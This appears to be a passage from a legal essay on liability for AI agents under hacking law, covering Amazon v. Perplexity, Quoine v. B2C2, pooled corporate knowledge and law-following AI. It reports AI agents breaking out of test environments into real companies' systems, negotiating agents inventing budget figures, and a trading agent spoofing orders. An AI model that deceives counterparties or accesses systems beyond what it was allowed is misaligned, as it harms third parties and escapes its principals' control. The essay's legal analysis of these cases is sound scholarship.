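After AI agents broke into real companies' systems during security tests in July 2026, lawyers asked whether the agents' developers could be liable under these provisions. A law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) points to the recklessness standard in § 1030(a)(5)(B). A prosecutor might argue that a company acts recklessly if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it with some connection to the internet.

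This may well be reckless, but in that provision recklessness applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional. A company that locks an agent in a test environment and underestimates its ability to get out has risked unauthorised access but not intended it. § 1030(a)(5)(C) also requires intentional access, although it requires no mental element for the damage. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to show that the agent's decision to break in counts as the company's intention.

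The note also cites *United States v. Morris*, which concerned a student whose self-copying program spread across the internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to disable them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute then required intent only for the access. The case may be of limited use as a precedent for autonomous agents, because Morris intended the break-ins. His program needed no further instructions once released, and he could not have listed its victims, but he had designed it to guess passwords and exploit particular flaws. The developer of an agent that finds its own way into a stranger's computer may not have planned any break-in.

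In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. According to the Mondaq note, this includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order sets which cases prosecutors pursue first, but it cannot change what they have to prove.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent did so in a dispute about shopping on Amazon. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If the user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. According to the National Law Review, the servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser then communicates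 with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to have Comet identify itself to websites when the agent was active. Such identification would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected accounts, but stays pending appeal prevented the order from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

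On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set aside the lower court's order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a legal entity such as a company. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that Perplexity's Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Either Perplexity or the user therefore had to be the one accessing Amazon. The judges chose the user because her browser entered Amazon's system, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent advice.

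They also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were committing a crime, a customer who asked the Assistant to find batteries might be guilty of helping to commit it.

Under this ruling, the conduct and the knowledge belonged to different parties. Amazon had warned Perplexity, so Perplexity knew that Amazon had forbidden the agent. But it was the user who accessed the site, and the user might never have heard of the warning. A compliance check that tested only whether there was an access and whether somebody knew it was forbidden would find a violation by combining the user's act with Perplexity's knowledge. For a violation, the same party must have accessed the site and known that this was forbidden. The judges did not need to examine what either party knew, or whether the Assistant had any intentions,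 because Amazon's claim against Perplexity failed on the question of who had accessed the site.

McCarthy notes that the court kept its holding narrow. The judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for compensation, and whether evidence that Perplexity had more control over the Assistant would change the result. The National Law Review suggests that a court might decide differently if a provider's own servers contacted the website, or if the agent acted without a specific instruction from the user. Both can be true when a developer tests an agent on its own machines, so the ruling gives such a developer little protection.

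Attribution under this statute may therefore depend on which computer sends a message. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, it might become the party that accesses Amazon, even if the user's request and everything the Assistant does in the shop stayed the same. This is reasonable for a statute about entering computers, but it would be a poor general test of responsibility, because a company could choose a design under which its customers count as the ones acting.

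In a footnote to the ruling, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A breach of contract ordinarily requires no mental element, so Amazon would not have to show what a customer knew or intended. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, worries that people could then incur serious liability by accident unless they check the terms of every site before sending an agent there.

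Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That same day, customers who sent Meta's assistant Muse to the store were seeing a notice that unauthorised agents breach Amazon's conditions of use, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

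At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim avoids the difficulty about tools, because employees are people with intentions and a company can be held responsible for them. By 1 December, a judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

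Congress could settle the matter by making the operators of AI agents liable for intrusions that nobody ordered. Sokhansanj (October 2026) wrote in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that such action may still be needed, since hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. An amendment would have to say whether the operator must have known of the risk. Without that requirement, a careful company whose agent escaped through a flaw that nobody could have found would be as liable as one that took no precautions.

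### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v. B2C2

A court in Singapore had faced a similar problem in 2020, in a case where both parties traded through software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written by its co-founder Maxime Boonen. He had given the program a fallback price to use when it had data on too few orders to calculate a real one. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine emptied the order book, and B2C2's program offered to sell the currency ether at its fallback price of about ten bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system, which was automatically closing the positions of some customers who had borrowed to trade, bought at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

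Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, as in England, one party's mistake about the terms can void a contract if the other party knew of it. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades at the time, and the judges did not attribute beliefs to the program. The majority of the Court of Appeal therefore considered the state of mind of Boonen, who had written it. They asked whether, when he wrote it, he had known or should have realised that anyone who accepted such a price would be making a mistake, and had meant to profit from that mistake. They would also have counted anything he learned before the trades. They found that he had chosen the price as a precaution, so they upheld the contracts.

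Lord Mance, an English judge on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades, and he thought such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, using a computer should not improve a party's position merely because no human was watching.

The majority's approach suits a program like Boonen's, which does exactly what its code specifies. He had chosen the price himself, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. The decoy agent's engineer never chose to place decoys. A court asking what she knew when she started the training would find that she wanted a profitable agent and had read that some of them learn to spoof, but not that she intended to cancel any orders. The judges in *Quoine* limited their reasoning to *deterministic* programs, which always respond in the same way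 to the same input, and recognised that more autonomous systems might need different rules. A trained network can be deterministic too, so determinism doesn't quite capture the relevant difference, which is whether anyone decided what the program would do.

The Ninth Circuit looked at the person who was using the agent when it entered the site, while the Singapore court looked mainly at the person who had written the program earlier. A compliance check modelled on *Quoine* would need design documents and the programmer's messages as well as a log of the run.

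### Treating the agent's state as its principal's

Gervais and Nay would generally attribute an AI agent's conduct to its *principal*, the person or company that builds, owns or instructs it. Contract law already does something similar, since American statutes on electronic transactions recognise contracts made by unsupervised "electronic agents", and the decision to deploy the software counts as the intention to be bound. A company that tells an agent to negotiate the best available terms would therefore bear the risk of a bad bargain, as it would with a human negotiator.

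In one of Gervais and Nay's experiments, an AI agent for the buyer and another for the seller negotiated a software licence a hundred times. Their instructions did not mention lying, but the agents invented budget ceilings and costs. An employer is generally liable for misrepresentations that an employee makes within the scope of her authority, and Gervais and Nay see no reason to treat an AI negotiator more leniently. This seems fair for compensation, because the company gains from the misrepresentations and can supervise the agent better than the victim can.

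Criminal punishment needs a stronger justification. If the agent's intention automatically became the owner's, an owner who had forbidden lying and tested for it could go to prison for a lie he had tried to prevent. Gervais and Nay do not propose this, and they also reject treating the agent as a criminal, since it cannot meaningfully be blamed or punished. Attributing the agent's intention to a company that can only be fined is easier to defend. But the company would then be criminally liable however careful it had been, so the mental element would no longer protect careful companies.

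### Adding up what a company knows

Another proposal is to combine what everyone in a company knows. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly cashed several cheques at once, each below the $10,000 reporting threshold but together worth more. The court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew.

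Logicians call this *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of *p* at a point (*r*, *m*) exactly when

*p* holds at every point (*r*′, *m*′) of *R* with localᵢ(*r*′, *m*′) = localᵢ(*r*, *m*) for every member *i* of the group.

Suppose a clerk knows that the patient in bed 12 is allergic to penicillin, a pharmacist knows that tray B contains penicillin, and a care robot knows that it is giving tray B to bed 12. None of them knows that an allergic patient is getting penicillin, but together they have distributed knowledge of it, because it is true in every possible run that fits all three local states.

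Pooling knowledge removes an incentive to keep departments ignorant of each other, and it would stop a company from dividing a suspicious task among several agents so that none of them understood it. But it also counts facts that nobody has put together and perhaps nobody could have. An AI company whose agents hold a million conversations a day would count as knowing a huge number of things, including some that follow only from combining two customers' confidential messages. The English Court of Appeal rejected pooling for an individual when it quashed Mohammed Kuddus's conviction, because his colleague had read the customer's allergy warning but he had not.

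Intentions are harder to combine than knowledge. Suppose a trading firm has one agent that places offers and another that withdraws offers whose prices are out of date. If the firm's intention were the sum of theirs, it would intend both to offer and to cancel, which sounds like spoofing. But neither agent is trying to mislead anyone, and the quoting agent does both jobs lawfully. In the bank's case, the offence required wilfulness, which the jury could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, rather than simply by adding up intentions.

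### Recklessness in deploying an agent

Gervais and Nay describe recklessness as one promising route for criminal law. It shifts attention from the moment of the harm to the earlier decision to deploy the agent, in which a human was certainly involved. The question is then whether that person knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

They support this with a second experiment, in which an agent had to build a working web server while the researchers removed software it needed, blocked its access to files and corrupted its settings. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to an easier goal, and it hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. Gervais and Nay argue that companies aware of such results cannot plausibly call it an accident when an agent persists in a sensitive setting. A company that refuses to run stress tests could be wilfully blind.

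This evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because an agent that tries hard to build a server may not be willing to break into somebody else's, and a company could know that its agent is persistent without being aware of a risk of crime. Tests that offer the agent an illegal shortcut would be much better evidence. Gervais and Nay report that an AI system, Claude Code, designed, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human guidance, so other researchers would need to repeat them before a court gave the results much weight.

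Recklessness is also not enough for some offences, including spoofing, health care fraud and unauthorised access under the CFAA. Gervais and Nay also suggest new *endangerment offences*, modelled on existing crimes of exposing people to danger. A company would commit one by releasing an inadequately controlled agent into a high-risk setting, even if there were no other primary offender and no harm occurred. It is difficult to define adequate control precisely enough for a company to tell in advance whether it is committing a crime.

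A rule of this kind also makes a company's records of risk more likely to be used against it. The Mondaq note advises companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a recorded analysis can be an effective defence. But the same document proves that the company was aware of the risk, which is one of the two elements of recklessness. It helps the company only if the recorded reasons for going ahead are good.

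### Duties on the agent itself

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue instead that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design AI agents that refuse to break a broad range of laws, including central parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when their principals order them to. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of persons. Earlier schemes for law-abiding machines mostly relied on programmers to translate statutes into code, but current language models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language.

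On this proposal, a norm against fraud would apply to the billing agent just as it does to a human clerk. Whether the agent complied would depend on its own knowledge and purpose, so it could violate the norm even if every manager was innocent. Applying the norm this way would be useful before anything went wrong, because a developer could test whether the agent refuses to inflate a bill, and a government department could decline to use an agent that doesn't refuse.

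Placing a duty on the agent does not settle who should pay or be punished when the agent breaks it. Gervais and Nay point out that agents can reappear in other versions, so punishing them after the fact has little force. Lawmakers would therefore still need a rule for the principal. The rule could make him compensate the victims of any violation by his agent, but impose criminal penalties only if he ordered the violation or recklessly ignored the risk. Developers might also use the agent's duty as an excuse, much as a company may blame a rogue employee whom it trained badly.

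The agent could also misunderstand the law. The trading agent with the outdated US Code was trying to obey the law and spoofed anyway. Having read an old edition would not ordinarily excuse a human trader, and it is hard to see why it should excuse an agent. The developer is responsible for keeping the agent's legal information up to date, and her failure to do so would be a matter of her own negligence, whatever the agent believed.
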